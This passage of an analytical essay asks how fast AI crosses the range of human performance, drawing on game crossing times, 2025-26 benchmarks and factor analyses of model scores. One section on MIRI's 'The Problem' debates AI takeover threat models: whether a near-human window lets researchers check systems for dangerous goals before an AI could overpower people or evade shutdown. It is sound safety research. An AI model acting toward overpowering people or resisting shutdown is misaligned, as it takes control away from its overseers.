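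The width of the range of human performance also affects how much warning people get. According to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, it determines how much time will pass between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten human survival.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case that the range of human intelligence is narrow in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that people deal only with other people, so the distance from the village idiot to Einstein looks to them like the whole scale of intelligence. He drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to the right. He pointed out that the idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal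 cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in his book *Superintelligence*. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

The essay is about how different the brains are, but many readers drew a conclusion from it about how fast AI would improve. Scott Alexander stated that conclusion in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

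One reply is that people differ widely in ability, however similar their brains. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both examples cover only people who were good enough to be in the laboratory or the contest. At the low end of the human range, some people do only slightly better at a task like recognising a cat than they would if they were unconscious.

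In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015), who founded AI Impacts, argues that the similarity of human brains does not show that AI will pass quickly through the range of human performance. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. Mending a broken one takes an afternoon, since nearly all the design work is already done, but an inventor whose own car has just reached two miles an hour may have two centuries of work ahead. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, a less intelligent person is more like the broken car, and an early AI is more like the inventor's. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI passing the level of the dead long ago did not mean it was about to pass the living.

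I find this convincing as a rebuttal, but it removes evidence from both sides.

 

AI Impacts is similarly cautious about its own evidence. Harmful mutations would make people differ widely in intelligence whether it was easy or hard to design, so a wide human range reveals little about how fast AI will cross it. The remaining evidence is the record of what machines have done.

### Crossing times in games and image recognition

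In 2020 AI Impacts published pages that date when AI entered and left the range of human performance on several tasks. The researchers compared ratings or error rates for some tasks and looked at who beat whom for others. The last column below shows how each figure changes with a different start or end date.

| Task | Beginner level | Top of the range | Years | Years with another start or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
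| Chess | 1957 | 2006, best rating | 49 | 40, ending with the defeat of the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017, best player | Over 30 | About 1, starting from the weakest professionals |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994, level with the champion | About 38 | About 51, ending with perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, strong professional | About 20 | Over 20, ending above every player |
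| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015, trained annotator | 3 | 4, with stricter standards at both ends |

The chess figure has the best-supported end date, but its start date is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of about 800 and says machines reached that level in 1957. That date comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the end date because a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902 that year, when the highest human rating was 2851. It didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win against Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall.

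These ratings also show no sign of progress slowing at the top of the human range, which fits the assumption that an ability keeps growing at the same rate after it passes human level. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. Ratings from games between programs may not match human ratings exactly.

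How long AI took to cross the human range in Go depends almost entirely on where the measurement starts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. Programs of that period had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments. The end of the crossing is clearer, since AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By these dates, the crossing took more than 30 years. But as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the era, by four games to one. Measured from professional level, the crossing took months.

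Some people cite an even shorter time, the three days that AlphaGo Zero, a later program, took to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. This is the training time of one finished design, and it leaves out the decades that researchers spent learning how to build such a program. The surplus depends on the dates when the best available systems reach each level.

The records for draughts are poorer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its own data somewhat unreliable. It counts from about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television. The main evidence of that program's skill is that it could apparently beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook won the title but never beat Tinsley in a match. In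 2007 researchers worked out how to play from the opening position without ever losing, so draughts has something close to a ceiling on how far a program could surpass human players.

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its start date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. They thought a program could have beaten a new player as early as 1998, the year the game was released. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's program beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's standings, which is a high level but not the top of the range. Critics complained that the matches weren't a fair fight, as Scientific American reported, and Korzekwa notes that the program compares less well with people if it may not issue commands faster than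 they can. By October 2019, 21 years after the start date, DeepMind's program could beat 99.8 percent of human players, but the other 0.2 percent were still ahead, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

AI crossed the human range quickly in the one case outside games, taking about three years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In the usual test, a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people took the test and got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. A program first beat that median in 2012, with 84.7 percent. In 2015 another reached 95.5 percent, just above the 94.9 percent scored by the more accurate of two people who had trained for the task. Five people are a small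 sample. If the beginner's level were the best of their scores rather than the median, the 2012 program would have fallen short of it, and the crossing would have taken less than three years.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts' question, used the same 5.1 percent as the average human level rather than the trained human level. It put beginners at about twice that error rate and superhuman performance at half of it. By these definitions, AI crossed the human range from 2013 to 2017. For limit hold 'em, a form of poker, the project found 18 years between a program that played better than average in 1997 and an unbeatable one in 2015. But being unbeatable is a much higher standard than being better than the best person. A program beat a team of professionals in about 2007, and using that as the endpoint would shorten the crossing to ten years.

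In most of these games, AI took decades to cross the human range measured from beginner level, and a few years or less measured from professional level. It is hard to say how far this carries over to other work. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out another bias, which is that people only stage contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. The list is therefore likely to leave out tasks where machines crossed the human range almost at once, such as arithmetic.

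When AI crosses the human range slowly, it can also be better than people at some parts of the task and worse at others. Alexander suggests that self-driving cars spent years in the human range because they had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice, and the two averaged out. On this view, a machine can be at human level for decades without performing much like a human. Alexander thought this explanation was true but incomplete, and still found it surprising that the averages fell inside the human range so often.

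The pattern may be different again for whole jobs. In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Karnofsky finds it a bit weird to suppose that AI could entirely replace low-skilled workers and then need decades more to replace scientists. AI might need human-level language, logic, motor control and social skills to do everything even the least skilled tenth of people can do. A system that does science could manage without some of those and might come first. If so, AI won't move through the labour market from the least skilled jobs to the most skilled, and the time between its "beginner" and "expert" jobs could even be negative.

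### The 2025 dispute over "The Problem"

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, presents an extreme version of the fast view. It claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. MIRI called this pattern so common that it was barely worth mentioning, and said it would be incredibly strange if it broke for the skills that AI still lacked, such as novel science and engineering.

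A critic commenting on the essay asked for a citation and listed counterexamples: Go, chess, mathematics, writing essays, writing code, telling whether a picture contains a dog, and buying things on the internet. The critic wrote that the claim is nearly true for Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals.

A defender agreed that the sentence was hyperbole and gave dates that support the critic. Go programs could play tolerably in 2009 and took about eight years to surpass every human player. Chess programs took about 40 years to make the same progress. AI had been writing essays and code since about 2020, and in 2025 its work was still comparable with people's. But the defender thought that the claim held for tasks defined narrowly enough. Suppose a business needs to identify dogs with an error rate below 10 percent, and skilled people achieve 5 percent.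 The breakthrough program of 2012 can't meet that requirement. A program from 2014 or 2015 can, and it is immediately the better choice because it is also faster, cheaper and never tired.

This makes the sentence defensible but weaker. Any gradual improvement looks sudden if the task is defined as passing a mark near the top of the human range, and the dog-spotting program is faster and cheaper than people but only as accurate. Speed and price belong in any comparison between a machine and a worker, but they don't show that the machine's other abilities quickly exceed the human range.

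The defender then proposed a milder version, in which people usually can't compete with AI within a handful of years of it becoming competitive with professionals. That fits the record much better, including the last stretch of Go. Another critic replied that the change mattered a lot, because AIs about as good as people at software engineering, research and other remote work would then exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. During those years, everyone would see how important AI was, and researchers could study the systems for signs of dangerous goals, use them for safety work, and give them tasks too risky to entrust to anything smarter. This critic judged that a window of three years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

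MIRI's defenders were not persuaded that the window would help much. One doubted that anyone could predict it well enough to plan around it. Another argued that experience with weaker systems doesn't remove the central danger, because at some point an AI will be strong enough to overpower people for the first time, and the safeguards have to work then. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, written from outside MIRI, similarly concludes that when AI overtakes humanity matters more than how smoothly it does so, though a smoother passage might give people more chances to shut it down.

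The two sides disagree more about how valuable the period of near-human performance would be than about how long it would last. But the benefits the critics describe depend on systems being near human level at all the relevant kinds of work at the same time. If AI spends five years in the human range at programming and another five at scientific judgement, but the two periods don't overlap, there may never be a system that resembles a human researcher.

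Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that developers work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should increase steadily, and a slightly worse system should come before any extremely capable one (quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo contained very little that was new but still broke the trend in Go.

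The evidence so far has favored Christiano on how long AI takes to go from beginner to expert. Yudkowsky agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but noted that this stretch made up less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. That is about five years, much longer than the day in Alexander's illustration but much shorter than the half-century in chess.

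### Two benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

AI has progressed faster on newer tests than it did in most of the games. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup.

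Eight months is a very short time, but it isn't quite a crossing time in AI Impacts' sense. The human reference is that people can solve every environment, but any one person may not solve them all, so full marks may be above a typical person's score. Without a beginner's score, it is also unclear how much of the climb was below the human range. And because the scale stops at 100 percent, it can't measure any lead over people. Astra's two results differ by 30 points, which shows that the date of a crossing can depend on the equipment around the model.

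The Remote Labor Index compares AI with a more demanding reference group, human professionals. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

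If an agent's work were exactly as good as the professionals', it would match or beat theirs at least half the time, so 41.3 percent is a little short of parity. If the difference in quality between the agent's work and the professional's follows a bell curve across projects, a success rate of 2.5 percent means that the agent is on average 1.96 standard deviations (SD) behind, and 41.3 percent means that it is 0.22 SD behind. By this rough calculation, it gained 1.7 SD in 13 months. These figures are based on variation across projects, while the formula for the surplus uses variation across people, so they can't be used in it directly. If the two were comparable, AI would be moving about three times as fast as the 0.5 SD a year in the earlier examples, and would cross a range of 6 SD in under four years.

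The start of this crossing also depends on which people the agents are compared with. Most adults have never worked as freelance designers or animators and would probably fail nearly all of these projects, so the agent that scored 2.5 percent may already have been ahead of the average person. The total score also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. An agent could score 41.3 percent by coming close to professional quality on every kind of project, or by doing some kinds very well and failing at others.

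## Whether AI abilities rise together or separately

A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at mathematics and chemistry questions too. Researchers often summarise this by saying that a single general ability accounts for most of the differences between AI models. The evidence for a general ability is strong, but we can infer very little from it about when each ability will reach human level. It therefore gives little reason to expect all abilities to reach human level at about the same time, which would leave the first general system only slightly above that level.

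### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by the benchmark's standard deviation, so +1 means one standard deviation better than the average model in the table. Then they calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates.

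Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first principal component. Its share of the total variance measures how well a single number per model could stand in for the whole table. A second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is:

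(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81 percent. With twelve unrelated benchmarks it is 8 percent.

Factor analysis is similar, but it splits each benchmark's variance into a common part, which it shares with the other benchmarks, and a part of its own, which includes luck. The factors are based only on the common part. With a single factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. A loading of 0.76, for example, means that the factor accounts for 58 percent of the benchmark's variance. Some studies report a factor's share of all the variance and others its share of the common variance, so their percentages aren't always comparable.

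In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence, now known as *g*, explained the pattern (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). Students with an above-average vocabulary, for example, are usually also above average at mathematics and puzzles, though they may be much better at some of these than at others (Cato Unbound, *The Significance of the Flynn Effect*, 2007). Psychologists developed factor analysis to study people, and the first component it finds typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in their scores.

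The general factor, *g*, is a summary of correlations between test scores. Several different causes could produce those correlations, and psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as its speed. Others think test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes, or because abilities help one another develop. Brookings describes a model by William Dickens that reproduces the important facts about *g* without any common physiological cause.

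### The general factor in AI

AI models usually show a stronger general factor than people do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found this early on. Ilić and Gignac thought it plausible that the factor's strength was somewhat inflated, because the benchmarks were more alike than the tests psychologists give to people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor on which they all loaded above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, whose benchmarks range from academic questions to imitations of paid work. Krakauer used five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

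*AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity in six domains. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 tests from psychology experiments, such as repeating a list of digits backwards.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component, share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
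| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

The creativity factor still accounts for 76.8 percent after a statistical correction for reasoning ability, so it reflects more than general reasoning. Correlations between individual benchmarks are also high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's result on a mathematics test predicts its coding results nearly as well as it predicts its other mathematics results.

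Zhu's study is especially useful because Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported which predictions failed. Zhu predicted that the first factor would carry more than half of the common variance, and it carried 74.5 percent. Zhu also predicted that the factor would follow release date, and date accounted for about half of the variation in it. A further prediction, that removing the effect of date would lower the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points, failed because the share fell by 14.9. The margin of error ran from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, so this result is weak evidence for or against the prediction.

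Zhu's other failed hypothesis was that four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional work or tasks that take several steps with tools, would form their own factor. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from all the others, a simple average of the others accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors accounted for 81 percent, which confirmed the last hypothesis, though the simple average did better with another family of prediction methods. At least on these tests, skill at economic tasks mostly rises with skill at other tasks.

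### One number for each model

If one number per model is nearly enough, researchers can use it to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent and a model two units above it scores 88 percent.

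Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variance on average. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

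Ho and colleagues say that capability isn't really a single number, and the errors in their predictions support this. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham examined what the single number leaves out. The first component of Epoch's data captured about half of the variance, and the second was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still had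 the advantage in software engineering, but that the mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point on the index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world and thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence.

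In the deep world, a skill that lags behind improves with the rest even if nobody works on it. In the contingent world, it can stay the same while everything else improves, so a skill that is hard to train, or that few customers ask for, could end up very far behind.

### Reasons to discount the figures

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and "unsaturated", meaning that the best models haven't reached the top score. These criteria are sensible for tracking progress, but they don't give a random sample of abilities, because the selection depends partly on what current AI can do. The essay *General capability* describes benchmarks as "substantially endogenous to the models".

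Factor analysis makes this selection stricter. If every model scores zero on a test, or every model gets full marks, the scores don't vary, so researchers can't calculate a correlation and have to leave the test out. Hendrycks and colleagues scored leading models near zero on long-term memory storage. An ability like that can't weaken the general factor, however important it is, because it never enters the calculation. These studies are therefore most likely to leave out the abilities that are most likely to determine the last threshold.

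The low figure in the table supports this worry. Hou and colleagues used tests that psychologists had designed for people, and their first component accounted for only 39 percent of the variance, or 27 percent after they removed the effect of model size. This is closer to the human figure than to the other AI results. But noisy measurement may explain part of the low figure. In one task, models had to place a high or low wager on their answers, and 37 of the 54 always chose the same wager, apparently because they were biased toward one label. The study also covered only models with downloadable weights.

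Release date is another reason for caution. Newer models are better at almost everything, and this shared trend can make two unrelated abilities look closely connected. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Suppose that two abilities both improve by one unit a year, and that models of the same age vary on each ability for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of one unit. The correlation between the two abilities will be 0.75 across models released evenly over six years, but only 0.08 across models from a single year.

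Real benchmark data include models from very different periods. As Epoch AI points out, METR's time-horizon measurements run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two models the same way. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the five-benchmark data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. The trend therefore explains some of the general factor, but most of it remains.

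Removing the trend over time helps show whether, of two models released this month, the one that is better at mathematics is also better at coding. But whether abilities rise together over the years is a question about the trend itself, so answering it requires keeping the trend.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 sets of reasoning and language problems and found a factor that accounted for 72 percent of the common variance. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was partly a stand-in for size. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

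Kearns then built a model of the scores that takes size into account, and the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41 and 36 percent of the common variance, and a smaller one with 14 percent. Size was probably not the reason, because Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation between ability and test results, and a version with the rescaling but without size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling made the first factor stronger instead. The number of factors seems to depend a good deal on such choices. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, with 29 models and 27 tasks, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, with 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

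Even large samples may contain less information than their size suggests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of which were modified copies or mixtures of a few originals. They still found a strong general factor that rises with model size, along with smaller factors specific to each benchmark. But when they ranked the models by the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent.

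### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has declined since. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released in the following six months. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 80 percent over the same periods, and then to 64 percent for later models. Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories at first all relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

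This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. The first two figures come from seven models each, and the figure of 64 percent comes from four. With seven models and five benchmarks, the first component of a table of random numbers will explain more than 58 percent of the variance about one time in twenty. Krakauer also tested for a second factor but could not confirm one in any sample large enough to test.

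The time trend may explain part of the drop from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer says it can't, because models within one period came out only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and scores on one of the five benchmarks, a set of competition mathematics problems, were rising by 34 percentage points a year. The trend could therefore inflate the earlier figure much more. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, so models could differ less on the easier tests.

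Zhu's July 2026 snapshot still has one dominant component, so the factor has not collapsed. But the snapshot can't show whether the factor has weakened, because it uses different benchmarks and covers a different range of models.

### Two meanings of "uniform"

None of these studies needs data on how well people do on the tests. Suppose three successive models have the following scores, measured in standard deviations above or below the human average.

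| Ability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Learning on the job | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Mathematical ability and the ability to learn on the job are perfectly correlated across the models, so one factor accounts for all of the variance. Yet every model is 3 SD better at mathematics than at learning on the job. If the pattern continues, the fourth model will learn on the job as well as an average person and be 3 SD above average at mathematics.

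Factor analysis can't detect the gap between the two abilities because its first step removes it. Researchers subtract each row's average and divide by its standard deviation, which turns both rows into −1, 0, +1. The result would be the same if the models had scored −30, −29 and −28 at learning on the job. The gap can even grow without affecting the correlation. If the scores for learning on the job had been −3, −2.5 and −2, the correlation would still be perfect, but at that rate the models would not reach human level at it until the seventh model, which would be 6 SD above the human average at mathematics.

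Abilities can be "uniform" in two senses. They can move together, so that a model that is better at one is better at the others. Or a single system can be equally far above or below the human average at everything. Either can occur without the other. For example, if one model scores 0.1 above the human average at mathematics and 0.1 below it at writing, and another scores the reverse, the correlation between the two abilities is −1, but both models are very close to the human average at both.

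Whether abilities rise together is a question about a group of models, while whether they are at similar levels can be asked of a single system. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction and proposes measures of generality and capability that apply to a single agent without comparing it with a population.

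The surplus depends on how level the system is with people when it passes the last threshold. Suppose that a single factor G really does determine every ability, and that the level of ability *i* relative to people is:

levelᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢG

Ability *i* reaches human level when G equals −aᵢ/bᵢ. The last ability reaches it when G equals the largest of these values, G*, and the surplus of ability *i* over human level is then aᵢ + bᵢG*. All the surpluses are zero only if −aᵢ/bᵢ is the same for every ability. But standardising the scores removes both aᵢ and bᵢ, so a surplus can be any size even when one factor explains 100 percent of the variance.

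Haznitrama and colleagues report a strong general factor across 156 models. But several of the ten models they tested directly scored close to zero on the hard picture version of a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, where people scored 0.88 out of 1.

### Why correlated scores don't mean correlated dates

With human scores for each benchmark, the single-number approach could help estimate when AI would reach human level on each one. In an invented example on Ho and colleagues' scale, two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. The first has a difficulty of 1 and people score 73 percent, so a model needs a capability of 2 to match them. The second has a difficulty of 3 and people score 88 percent, so a model needs a capability of 5. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, AI would reach human level on the second benchmark about five and a half years after the first, even though a single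 number determines a model's scores on both. Epoch's index alone can't show this gap, because it compares models with other models.

Abilities that are correlated at any one time can still improve at different rates. Flynn illustrates this with the decathlon in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*. Athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others, so factor analysis would find a general athletic ability. But better shoes or a new jumping technique could still raise the standard in some events much more than in others over time. Similarly, people's scores on intelligence tests have risen over the generations, but Brookings notes that the gains on different tests have not been proportional to how strongly each test reflects *g*.

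A correlation between crossing times, such as a chip shortage would produce, is also a different quantity. Each ability has only one crossing time, so the correlation can't be calculated from a single history and makes sense only across the different ways history could go.

Even a strong general factor in benchmark scores is weak evidence of how strong that correlation is, because the scores look much the same in Burnham's deep and contingent worlds. In the deep world, anything that held back the one underlying ability would delay every crossing time. In the contingent world, a failed research project could delay one ability and leave the rest on schedule.

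## How uneven current models are when measured against people

Two abilities can be perfectly correlated across models and still be at very different levels relative to people, so a general factor doesn't show how uneven any one model is. To measure that, researchers have to compare the model with people on each ability separately. Several groups have done this since 2025, but they chose different abilities and different people, and only some report results in human SDs, the unit for a surplus.

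### Scores in ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues give a model up to ten points in each of their ten domains, so the total is a percentage. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
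| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and none for long-term memory storage. The storage tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and naming someone the user introduced the day before. Compared with GPT-4, GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and gained nothing in storage, retrieval or speed.

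GPT-5's ten scores have a higher standard deviation than GPT-4's, at 3.1 points compared with 2.7, but memory storage accounts for the whole increase. Across the other nine domains, the standard deviation fell slightly, from 2.67 points to 2.62. The scale also limits how uneven a model can look. The standard deviation would be zero for a model with no points in any domain or full marks in all of them, and it has the most room to vary when the average is in the middle. Given the models' averages, the largest possible standard deviation is about 4.4 points for GPT-4 and 5.0 for GPT-5. The two models are at similar percentages of their maximums, 60 percent for GPT-4 and 63 percent for GPT-5.

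It is also unclear how these points relate to people's scores. A model with four points for visual processing might be better than 1 percent of adults or better than 20 percent. Full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the tests, which most graduates could not do. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

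*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) provides a few of the missing comparisons. Khoja is also a co-author of the ten-domain definition. On part of a spatial reasoning test, people average 88.9 percent, while GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8 percent. On a spatial memory test, GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o but still below the average person. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

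Nobody seems to have published an official score for a newer model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, relied on their original table. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

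Each domain score is an average, and some hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 gets its three points for speed by reading, writing and doing arithmetic quickly, and gets none for the other seven speed tasks, such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. For working memory, it gets full marks on text tasks and none on sound tasks. With the same abilities, GPT-5 would have had a more uneven profile if the researchers had grouped the tasks by medium (text, sound, pictures) instead of by mental faculty.

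### Scores that punish gaps

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores with a family of averages that give increasing weight to low scores. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The final score is the average over the whole family. By this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5 from 58 percent (the paper's figure for the ordinary average) to 24 percent.

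A single score of zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are. To avoid this, the paper replaces any zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Using 1 percent instead would give about 39 percent. The stricter averages therefore depend on exactly how bad a model is at its worst ability, and a test that nearly every model fails completely can't measure that.

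### Strengths that cover for weaknesses

In everyday use, GPT-5 seems more balanced than its scores because users and developers work around its gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two of these workarounds, which they call "capability contortions".

The context window, the text a model can take into account at once, can partly make up for the lack of long-term memory. If a programmer puts an entire codebase into it, the model will behave as if it had worked on the project before. This is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and it doesn't work for jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated experience, because the window is too small to hold it all.

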